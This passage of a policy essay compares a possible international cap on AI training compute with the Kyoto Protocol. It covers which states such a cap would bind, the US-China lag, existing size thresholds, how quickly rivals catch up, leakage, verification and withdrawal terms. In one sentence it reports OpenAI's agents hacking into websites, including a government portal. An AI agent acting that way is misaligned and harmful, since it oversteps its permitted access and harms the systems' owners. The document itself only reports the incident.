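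But a threshold works only if governments accept the figures that trigger it, and Kyoto's reporting rules for exempt states were too light to produce such figures. In 2006, China's latest official emissions inventory was for 1994, and China did not publish one for 2005 until late 2012. Based on its own reports, China would not have reached the threshold until the first commitment period was almost over.

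## Which states a first AI limit would bind, and who would object

The Kyoto Protocol exempted China, the rival that American senators feared most, from its emissions limits. An AI limit on the leading states would normally bind China from the start, because companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable systems. That would remove the main American complaint about which states Kyoto bound. But it would make agreement harder in another way, because each government would have to limit a technology that it hopes to use to outdo the other.

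### How far ahead the United States is

Estimates of how far Chinese AI models trail American ones agree fairly well. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, wrote that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A year earlier, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues put the lag at about six months in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of more capable AI. Epoch AI, a research institute that does not campaign for a halt, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023.

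The gap in computing capacity is wider. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found about 75 per cent of the computing power in their dataset in the United States and 15 per cent in China. These shares are rough, because the data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity and ended in March 2025. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, as saying China is "probably many years behind" in making its own chips, though he was defending American export controls.

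If those shares still hold, a limit on the United States alone would cover about three quarters of the capacity for large training runs, and a limit on both countries would cover about nine tenths. The states that Kyoto bound produced only about a quarter of world emissions.

### One cap and three lists

Suppose a treaty forbids any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. The total depends on how many chips a company uses, how fast they work and for how long. With 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a company would reach the cap in about 96 days:

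10²⁶ ÷ (30,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 8.3 million seconds

By Epoch AI's estimates, leading American companies had already passed 10²⁶ in 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ by Scher and colleagues' figures, or one twenty-fifth of the cap. Chinese companies have probably trained much larger models since, but they publish few figures. The same cap would therefore force American companies to shrink their largest runs while perhaps leaving Chinese companies some room to grow. Kyoto's percentages similarly required a cut from the United States and allowed a rise in Australia.

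The treaty could apply this cap to the United States alone, to the United States and China, or to every state that hosts a training run above some smaller size, say 10²⁵ operations. The last rule might already cover France, home of the developer Mistral, and could later cover the United Arab Emirates, South Korea and India as they build larger data centres.

The table compares the three lists using the two tests in the Byrd-Hagel resolution and the three fairness arguments made for Kyoto.

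| | United States alone | United States and China | Every state hosting runs above 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled commitments for developing states, including China | Fails | Binds China but no other developing state | Binds any developing state that reaches the threshold, but sets no date |
| No serious harm to the US economy | Probably fails | Doubtful | Doubtful, with less risk from third countries |
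| Contribution to the problem | Supports it | Supports it, more strongly for the United States | Weak for newcomers |
| Capacity to bear the cost | Supports it | Supports it, with some doubt about China | Mostly supports it |
| Basic needs | No objection | Little objection | Little objection if poor states can still use AI |

On a strict reading, a treaty that bound only the two leaders would fail the Senate's first test, since India and Gambia would have no commitment. But it would meet the demand most senators cared about. A threshold comes closer to the test's wording, but Byrd wanted scheduled commitments, and a state that never hosted a large training run would never have one.

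The threshold in the example is also lower than the cap, so a party to the treaty would join the list before it could break the cap. A small state would avoid inspections and paperwork but give up the right to train above 10²⁶ operations, whereas Kyoto's exempt states could increase their emissions without limit. If every state joined, the threshold version would therefore be a universal cap, with lighter duties for states far below it.

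The second test is harder to pass because AI companies and their suppliers now account for so much American investment. Scher and colleagues propose a much stricter cap of 10²⁴ operations, which they accept would give up the American lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets. A looser cap would cost less, but any cap low enough to stop the leading companies would narrow their lead. If the treaty bound only the United States, much of the lost business could go to Chinese companies. Binding China as well would prevent that, but American companies would still lose the returns they expect from larger models.

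American companies have built most of the leading systems and caused some of the worst known accidents. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* mentions that OpenAI's agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal. The argument from contribution therefore applies first to the United States. Bessent blames China instead, and said in a television interview that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models (quoted in Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). A treaty based on contribution would have to settle that dispute or find wording that avoided it.

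The argument from need is much weaker for AI training than it was for emissions. A poor family might have had no way to cook without burning fuel, but nobody needs a training run of 10²⁶ operations to secure a basic living. A clinic in Kenya may come to depend on AI, but a cap on training would leave existing models available. Shue's distinction between subsistence and luxury would therefore support binding the largest developers wherever they are, while protecting poor people's access to existing systems.

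### Size thresholds already in law

Some governments already apply rules only to large developers, although none of these rules caps training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must test the model, protect it against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The rules cover models sold in the European Union wherever their developers are based, so an American or Chinese company cannot avoid them by training at home.

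California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety plan, apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's approach.

These laws avoid one of Kyoto's problems because a company becomes bound when it crosses the threshold, and no other company has to approve the change. Under Kyoto, South Korea could double its emissions and remain exempt. The European rules apply to any start-up that trains a large enough model, whatever its country's income.

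The choice of threshold still decides who is covered. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, are below the European threshold but above the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft. A fixed threshold also corresponds to more capable models each year, because better algorithms and data let developers achieve more with the same amount of computing. A treaty would need a way to revise its threshold without another round of ratification, which delayed changes to Kyoto for years.

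### The American objections

Trump said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". At a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, Daily Sabah reports. But he told Fox News after the trip that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", so long as they did not destroy "trillions of dollars of value". Frudd reports those remarks, as well as Trump's view that "whoever wins SI wins". (SI, for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI.)

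Trump's position leaves room for a deal with China if it costs little and keeps the American lead. A cap of 10²⁶ operations would meet neither condition. His condition about trillions of dollars is close to the Senate's old test of serious economic harm, so China's participation would not guarantee that a treaty would pass.

Trump's government has so far preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September he signed a White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls and outside audits, but nobody can enforce the accord in court. It covers only American companies, so in a loose sense the United States has already gone first, but the promises leave those companies free to train models of any size.

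Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, objects to a moratorium because he thinks the United States would lose its edge to China. He also says AI companies can regulate themselves, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). Binding China would answer the first objection but not the second. In the Byrd-Hagel debate, some senators similarly wanted China in a treaty, while others wanted no treaty.

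Republicans lost the November elections, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects Democrats to try to pass AI legislation after they take both houses in January. Some want to go much further than regulation, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, who called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A simple majority can pass a bill, but Trump could veto it, and a treaty would need two thirds of the Senate.

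### Companies that want to slow down

Amodei called in September for AI companies to slow progress, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the idea. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned that month, warning that AI could kill everyone. In October, recently departed employees of AI companies testified to New York's city council about the risks. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, argued that society should not accept a "handover" to AI and that researchers would have to leave their "default path", as VOA reports.

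The most specific company proposal is Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November. Amodei wants Congress to stop companies from using a new frontier model to develop its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, a period regulators could extend. According to *Anthropic* (2026), an article in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, he would also require common standards for assessing risk, strict testing, and independent evaluators inside the companies.

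American law would impose the wait, so it resembles the version of the cap that binds only the United States. If each wait delayed the next American model by the full waiting period, and Chinese companies did not wait, a six-month American lead would disappear after two or three generations of models, and a twelve-month lead after four to six. The real loss would probably be smaller, because engineers could keep working with older models, but the possibility of losing the lead shows why Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China.

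Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait that exempts safety work. It also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Google, meanwhile, released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. This is a small example of one leader slowing down while a rival carries on. Anthropic's shares rose 5 per cent on the day of Amodei's essay, so investors apparently did not expect the delay to do much harm. But one day's trading on a six-week delay is weak evidence of what a treaty would cost.

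According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that rules for the largest labs would favour companies that can afford "armies of lawyers" and let them keep competitors out. He also complains that Amodei gives little thought to controlling the regulators. His first objection is weaker against a cap that only the largest companies can reach, because a small company would not have to comply until it grew. His second would apply to any of the three lists, and a treaty run by two governments might make regulators even harder to control.

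### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their governments' first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. A new series began in September 2026, during trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the September exchange as candid and constructive. Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, led the two teams, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網.

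Later that month the U.S. and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' statements. They match closely, except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence" and the Chinese government calls it AI.

Bessent said on 10 November that Washington wanted the two countries to share methods for testing models before release and to keep humans in control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. Bessent announced this on television, but VOA notes that no written statement after the talks included it.

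Neither government has proposed a cap on training in these talks. The Taiwanese report confirms that they scheduled another round for 27 November, but they do not appear to have published any result by early December. Even the 1992 climate convention, which set no binding limits, required governments to measure and report their emissions. The AI talks have not reached that stage, though an incident channel could make later talks easier by giving officials some practice in sharing information.

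### What China wants

China has refused to slow AI development. Its foreign ministry said in September that it saw no reason for a pause (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Правительство Китая отвергло призывы миллиардеров из технологической отрасли к замедлению развития ИИ*, published on a Russian technology site). Chinese AI experts took the same position in December, arguing that innovation should continue alongside work on safety and international cooperation (Kanchwala, 2026, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*).

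The American calls for restraint came with restrictions on China. In his September essay, Amodei also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the equipment to make them, and to act against smuggling and Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres. Beijing called his plan a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules, including those on remote access to data centres abroad.

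These controls let Washington limit some of the computing power available to Chinese companies without a treaty, whereas the Senate of 1997 had no way to stop China from burning coal. If an AI limit bound only the United States, China could therefore be exempt on paper and still face a limit it never accepted. Chinese officials would have good reason to reject that arrangement, even if it also held back American companies.

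Because of the controls, Washington could also offer China more chips for uses the treaty allowed if China accepted a cap, somewhat as the Montreal Protocol paid developing states to change their factories. The offer may be losing value, though. Bessent says Chinese buyers have ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips they can buy under licence, because China is trying to build its own.

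Chinese state media go further and treat the whole debate as a plan to hold China back. Qi's article in the *Global Times* quotes experts who say that both sides of Washington's debate over a slowdown share that aim. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) accuses American companies of protecting their dominance, noting that they were expanding their computing power and preparing to sell shares while calling for restraint. The second article has a point about the companies' conduct, but a company may be willing to slow down only if its rivals do too. A treaty that bound both countries would test whether the companies meant what they said.

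China still describes itself as a developing country, although its income per person is now close to the World Bank's line for a high-income one. In September 2025 Li Qiang, China's premier, said the country would not seek new special treatment in World Trade Organization negotiations, but officials insisted that it remained a developing country. An AI treaty could likewise bind China on the basis of its computing power without disputing that status. This might also satisfy the US Senate, whose complaint about the Kigali Amendment was that the Montreal Protocol treated China as a developing country.

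China's proposals are mostly about access to AI. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 says all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI. In 2024 it sponsored a UN resolution on helping developing countries build AI capabilities, and in 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. Xi told a conference there in July 2026 that unequal access could create "new historical injustices", as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports. He later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of large emerging economies.

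Xi has also called for AI to remain under human control, with more laws, monitoring and early warning. So China favours international cooperation on AI while rejecting a slowdown. In the climate talks, the G-77 and China wanted rich states to cut emissions first and to help poor ones. On AI, China still wants the leaders to help poorer states but no longer demands that they cut first, presumably because it is now one of them.

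### The view from states outside the list

A UN advisory body found in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) that 118 countries had joined none of seven prominent international efforts on AI governance. If those countries later faced rules written by the United States, China and Europe, they could reasonably suspect that the rules protected the states that wrote them.

Binding the leaders first would partly answer that suspicion. The companies with the most to lose would have to stop their largest training runs, while a company in Brazil that had trained a model with 10²⁴ operations could still train one with a hundred times as many before reaching the cap. The arrangement would be the reverse of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which let five states keep their nuclear weapons and forbade the other members to acquire any.

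But a cap on new training would leave the leading companies with models already trained above it. They could keep selling access to those models, while nobody else could lawfully train one of the same size. Better algorithms would eventually let newcomers match them within the cap, but by then the leaders would have had years of extra income and customers. A fairer cap might also restrict the use of the oldest models above the limit, or require their owners to offer poor countries cheap access, though it would be hard to persuade the US government to accept either rule.

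Latecomers would also want a say in where the limit is set. In Scher and colleagues' draft, an executive council governs the agreement, and its only initial members are the United States and China, though it could add other states with power over AI development. Starting with two members may be realistic, since few other states could undermine the agreement, but it would look like two powers deciding how far everyone else may develop AI. Other states might accept such a council more readily if rich and poor states had equal seats in decisions about money or access to computing, as they do on the committee of the Montreal Protocol's fund.

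Governments outside the two leading countries are divided. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, told the leaders in Shenzhen that it was "past time" for international frameworks. India, South Korea, Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have moved closer to the United States. They were among the nine partners that signed an American-led declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains on 15 November, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. These states expect to gain from American chips and investment, so some may resist a limit on American companies even if it does not apply to them. India also belongs to BRICS and can consider China's offer of open-source systems.

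### Proposals that borrow from climate treaties

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024), by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues at a Canadian think tank, proposed a general agreement on aims and institutions, with separate protocols on particular problems. The 1992 climate convention and the Kyoto Protocol followed this order. Starting with a general agreement helps governments agree on something before they settle the hardest points, but almost thirteen years passed between the adoption of the climate convention and Kyoto's entry into force. The convention's lists of countries also shaped the Protocol long after those countries' circumstances had changed. An AI convention would do better to set out how the bound states will be chosen than to name them.

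A few arrangements already resemble the Paris Agreement. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish safety plans, including the levels of risk at which they would stop. The signatories included Zhipu AI from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates as well as the main American labs. Each company chose its own levels, and several missed the February 2025 deadline. The White House accord added outside auditors but covered fewer countries. Almost every state made a pledge under Paris, but far fewer made a demanding one. Supporters of a similar AI agreement therefore need to explain why companies in a closer race would promise more.

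States could still use Paris-style pledges to report their large data centres and the biggest training runs on their territory before accepting any cap. Reporting would place little burden on the leaders and would give negotiators the figures they need to set a threshold. China did not supply comparable figures in time under Kyoto.

The principle of common but differentiated responsibilities is most useful for deciding who pays. The UN advisory body proposed a global fund for AI to help poorer states obtain computing power, data and skills, which follows the same reasoning as climate finance. Using the principle to give poor states a higher cap would be riskier. A poor state's power station adds only slightly to climate change, but one sufficiently dangerous AI system could cause a disaster regardless of where its developer trained it. Poor states therefore have a weak claim to a higher cap,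 even though they have a strong claim to help.

Robert Trager and colleagues put more weight on enforcement in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They propose an international body that would certify whether each state regulates AI properly. Members could refuse to sell AI chips to uncertified states, or to buy goods those states made with AI. These restrictions resemble Nordhaus's climate club and the trade bans in the Montreal Protocol.

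The ban on chips looks more practical than the ban on goods, because customs officers can inspect a shipment of chips but cannot tell whether a company used AI to design a shoe. The Montreal parties dropped the idea of banning goods made with CFCs for much the same reason. A chip ban would put the most pressure on states without a chip industry, so it could help two united leaders bring in the United Arab Emirates or India. It would put less pressure on China as Chinese manufacturers improved, and none on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

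## Where limits on AI differ from limits on emissions

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so a cut by one country helps a little even if no other country follows. A limit on the leading AI developers may not help even that much, because a dangerous system could come from any developer that remains free to build one. AI also spreads between countries faster than governments write treaties. Companies can move the work abroad online, and outsiders find AI development hard to measure.

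### How restraint adds up

A public good is a benefit that people share whether or not they helped to provide it. Economists had traditionally assumed that the amount everyone enjoys is the sum of what each person contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, added two other rules, in which each x is one contributor's effort:

total effort: amount = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

weakest link: amount = the smallest of x₁, x₂, …, xₙ

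best shot: amount = the largest of x₁, x₂, …, xₙ

If ten landowners each build a stretch of sea wall, the lowest stretch determines whether the land floods, so the wall is a weakest-link good. A vaccine is a best-shot good, because only one laboratory needs to succeed.

Barrett applied the distinction to treaties in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Cutting emissions depends on the total effort of all countries, while eradicating a disease depends on the least careful country, since one country that still has smallpox can reinfect the rest. Monaco emits too little to affect the climate much, as Anomaly (2009) points out in *Why Cooperate?*, a review of a later book by Barrett. But polio would not be eradicated if it survived in Monaco.

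Suppose that states with 60 per cent of world emissions cut theirs by a tenth. World emissions fall by 6 per cent (0.6 × 0.1) if other states' emissions stay the same, or by 4.8 per cent if increases elsewhere offset a fifth of the cut, and doubling the cut doubles the benefit.

Suppose that the leading AI developer would build a dangerous system in January 2028 and its nearest follower would do so seven months later. A limit that stops only the leader would delay the danger until August. A stricter limit on the leader would not delay it further, because the follower would still build its system then. Scher and colleagues use this reasoning to estimate that an American pause might gain about six months. They think a joint American and Chinese halt without global enforcement would probably gain a couple of years, until the next country caught up.

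The follower may also be less careful than the leader. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) notes that one company's strong security gives limited protection if its competitors release vulnerable systems. In a small example reported in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack. The Chinese company Z.ai lets anyone download GLM-5.3, and a limit on American developers alone would not have covered it.

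The delay would be longer if the follower depended on the leader. A follower can train its model on a better model's answers, copy published methods, or buy chips that the leader's country controls. If half of the follower's progress came from such help and the help stopped, the last seven months of work would take fourteen months. The delay would be shorter if the leader's engineers and investors moved to the follower. Even a short delay could be useful if researchers used it to find a reliable way to control advanced systems. Such a method would be a best-shot good, meaning that one laboratory could find it and give it to everyone.

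The value of limiting only some developers also depends on how likely each one is to cause a disaster. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing one in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 per cent. Stopping one developer lowers it to 7.8 per cent, almost a fifth less, so partial restraint works much as it does for emissions. If each developer's chance were 50 per cent, stopping one would lower the overall chance only from 97 to 94 per cent. Scher and colleagues believe that developers are not on track to control superhuman systems, so they want a halt to cover every country. Someone who worries about rarer accidents has more reason to value a limit on the leaders alone.

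Partial restraint does reduce some harms. Grey and Segerie describe harms that build up gradually as AI spreads, including job losses, disinformation and the concentration of power in a few companies or governments. If a country slows the replacement of its office workers with AI, more of them keep their jobs for longer, whatever happens elsewhere. The case for limiting only the leaders is therefore stronger for these harms than for a single catastrophic system.

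Hirshleifer found that people neglect weakest-link goods, which depend on the smallest contribution, less than goods that depend on total effort, because nobody else can make up for what they fail to do. Barrett's account of smallpox eradication gives an example. Eradication cost about $100 million more than ordinary control of the disease and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. The last country with smallpox had a strong reason to finish the job, since success would let it stop vaccinating too. The last country outside an AI limit would be tempted to carry on, because its developers could take the lead while everyone else stood still. Every government knows that smallpox at home is bad for it, but many expect their own country's AI to make them richer and safer. The last country would therefore stop willingly only if its government feared its own systems.

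### How quickly others catch up

Almost thirteen years passed between the Berlin Mandate of April 1995 and January 2008, when emissions first counted against a Kyoto limit. Trailing AI developers catch up with the leaders in months. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with individual lags ranging from four to fourteen months.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are about as close. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The actual lag may be longer. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. In October, Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months in hacking ability.

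Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says the gap between the best American and Chinese models has "closed almost completely". It is comparing performance, though, and a small difference in performance can still take months to make up. Whether the gap is measured in performance or in time, the exempt states would not be far behind.

If governments had begun talks in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and had kept to Kyoto's timetable, they would have agreed a text in November 2025, brought it into force in early 2033 and started counting towards the limits at the end of 2035. In March 2023, a list of states whose companies had built a model as capable as GPT-4 would have contained only the United States. By November 2025, four Chinese companies had released open-weight models that scored at least 15 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, so the list would have been out of date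 before anyone signed it.

Kyoto's list of states was outdated before its limits began, because China had become the largest emitter two years earlier. A list of the leading states in AI would have lasted longer. By Epoch AI's measure, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. But other countries have kept reaching capability levels that it reached earlier, and if a certain level is dangerous, it is still dangerous when the country reaching it is in second place.

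Kyoto was slow even for a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union began talks on limiting nuclear arms in November 1969, and their treaty restricting missile defences was in force by October 1972. An AI agreement between two governments might take effect as quickly, but three years is about five times the average Chinese lag in AI. Grey and Segerie add that AI involves more kinds of actor than climate policy and brings competitive advantages sooner.

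Open-weight models are a further problem for any treaty that binds only listed states. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer match frontier performance within a year. Once people have downloaded such a model, adding its developer's country to the treaty does not remove the copies, though leading states could still limit future models.

### Moving factories and moving computing

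To escape a carbon limit, the owner of an aluminium smelter has to build another smelter abroad, secure cheap power for it and ship the metal to customers. That takes years and a lot of money, which helps explain why economists found so little leakage from Europe's carbon market.

AI training is far easier to move abroad than heavy industry. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and each takes up two bytes. A line that carries 10 billion bits a second could send the whole model abroad in about 27 minutes. Sixty trillion bytes of training text would take about thirteen hours. If a company could rent enough idle chips in another country, it could resume training there almost at once.

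The supply of machines abroad limits how much work AI companies can move there. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. For a site that draws a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, the fastest current plan allows twelve months. On the rough shares given earlier, only about a tenth of the world's capacity for large training runs was outside the United States and China in early 2025, so American companies facing a limit at home could not have moved most of their work to third countries.

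Moving one smelter to a country without limits moves only that smelter's emissions, but one data centre in such a country may be enough to train a dangerous system. An AI treaty could therefore be failing even if the rate of leakage to countries it doesn't bind looked low.

Export controls on chips, which the United States already uses against China, could slow such a move. Factories in Taiwan make nearly all of the most advanced chips, using machines that a single Dutch company supplies, so governments that cooperated could cut off countries outside a limit. They would have to act early, because chips already delivered are hard to recover and a long delay between signing a treaty and enforcing it would let exempt countries stock up.

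Kyoto counted emissions by territory, so emissions from a German firm's factory in China did not count against Germany. A limit on American AI companies could instead cover their training runs anywhere in the world. OpenAI could not then avoid the limit by renting a data centre in the Gulf, but its engineers could still join a company based there.

### What inspectors can measure

A statistician can estimate a country's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels without site visits, using records of how much of each fuel the country produced, imported and exported. For example, burning a tonne of coal that is 70 per cent carbon releases about 2.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide (0.7 × 44 ÷ 12). Other countries' trade records provide a check. The records can be badly wrong, and in 2015 China raised its figures for coal use in some earlier years by as much as 17 per cent, but outsiders still know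 which quantities to look for.

Nobody can work out training compute from trade statistics alone. Satellite images may show a data centre and its power supply, but the chips inside could be training a new model or running an old one for customers. Even Epoch AI, which specialises in such estimates, labels its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 "speculative" and gives none for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

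Inspectors therefore need access to the chips used for training. Scher and colleagues propose that governments find these through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work, short-notice inspections and whistleblowers, and then monitor how their owners use them. Training runs between 10²² operations and the proposed cap of 10²⁴ would need approval. They argue that the task is manageable because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a few suppliers. In that respect AI is easier to police than carbon dioxide, which comes from hundreds of millions of engines and boilers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, adds that checking compliance will probably require governments to cooperate because the supply chain crosses so many borders. A limit on the leaders would therefore be harder to check unless exempt states opened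 their records too.

Even with perfect access, a fixed computing threshold would lose its meaning as methods improve. Epoch AI's figures show how much the computing needed for a given capability has already fallen.

| Model | Release | Training compute (operations) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (United States) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Grok 4 (United States) | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147 |
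| DeepSeek-V3.2 (China) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 (China) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 20 points higher than GPT-4 with a fifth as much computing, and about the same as Grok 4, which used perhaps 120 times as much as DeepSeek-V3.2. The scores have margins of error of several points, and the Chinese developers may have saved computing by learning from American models. Still, neither Chinese model in the table would have triggered a rule that extended limits to states once they hosted a training run above 10²⁵ operations, so an exempt country could catch up without becoming subject to the limits.

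A cap on computing therefore slows progress without stopping it, as Finke acknowledges. Scher and colleagues would also ban research that leads towards superhuman AI, and would use interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the ban. Enforcing it would be much harder than counting chips, because an engineer can carry a better training method in her head. Finke would prefer in principle to restrict what systems can do, such as copying themselves without help, but concedes that nobody has defined such limits well enough to stop a determined developer from evading them.

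### When a non-member catches up

Finke's paper is mainly about how an AI agreement should end, including how quickly a member should be able to leave. It assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed a cap on training compute, and that some countries outside the agreement have a much smaller but not negligible capacity to develop frontier AI. It also assumes that members cannot shut down one another's data centres and cannot reliably prevent or predict the growth of computing outside the group. Finke chose these assumptions to be pessimistic, and thinks it more likely that every country able to host frontier AI would join.

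In Finke's scenario, a non-member gets enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre. Since the fastest construction so far took about four months, Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal. Members that gave notice when construction began would then be free to exceed the cap by the time the data centre opened. Kyoto required a year's notice. Four months is short for a treaty but not extraordinary, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a sample of 86 agreements that Finke cites.

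The calculation assumes that members notice the site as soon as construction begins. If they noticed it two months late, the cap would bind them for two months after the site could open. With Kyoto's notice period, a member that gave notice on the first day of a four-month construction would still be bound for eight months after it finished, longer than the average gap between American and Chinese models. Tracking chip sales, as Scher and colleagues propose, would give earlier warning and make a longer notice period safer. A lower cap would make a longer notice period less safe, because a smaller data centre would be enough to reach the cap and might take less time to build.

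A short notice period also makes it easier to leave for worse reasons. A member that wanted to race could build data centres while obeying the cap on training, then announce its departure and start a larger run four months later. Finke would require a withdrawing state to cite extraordinary events, but governments have disagreed about such claims before. North Korea built a bomb even though the United Nations does not recognise its departure from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

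Leaving out the clause might not keep members in either. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state withdraw after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee, and Finke thinks a non-member's catching up would be a likely ground. (Negotiators who had read Finke's paper could hardly claim not to have foreseen it.)

Finke recommends that the agreement run for five years while a new organisation works out when it would be safe to relax the cap. If the parties could not agree on the organisation's conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country outside a deal between the United States and China could catch up well before the five years were over. Finke includes the withdrawal clause largely because of the risk that an outside country catches up, and would not recommend one if no such country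 had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.
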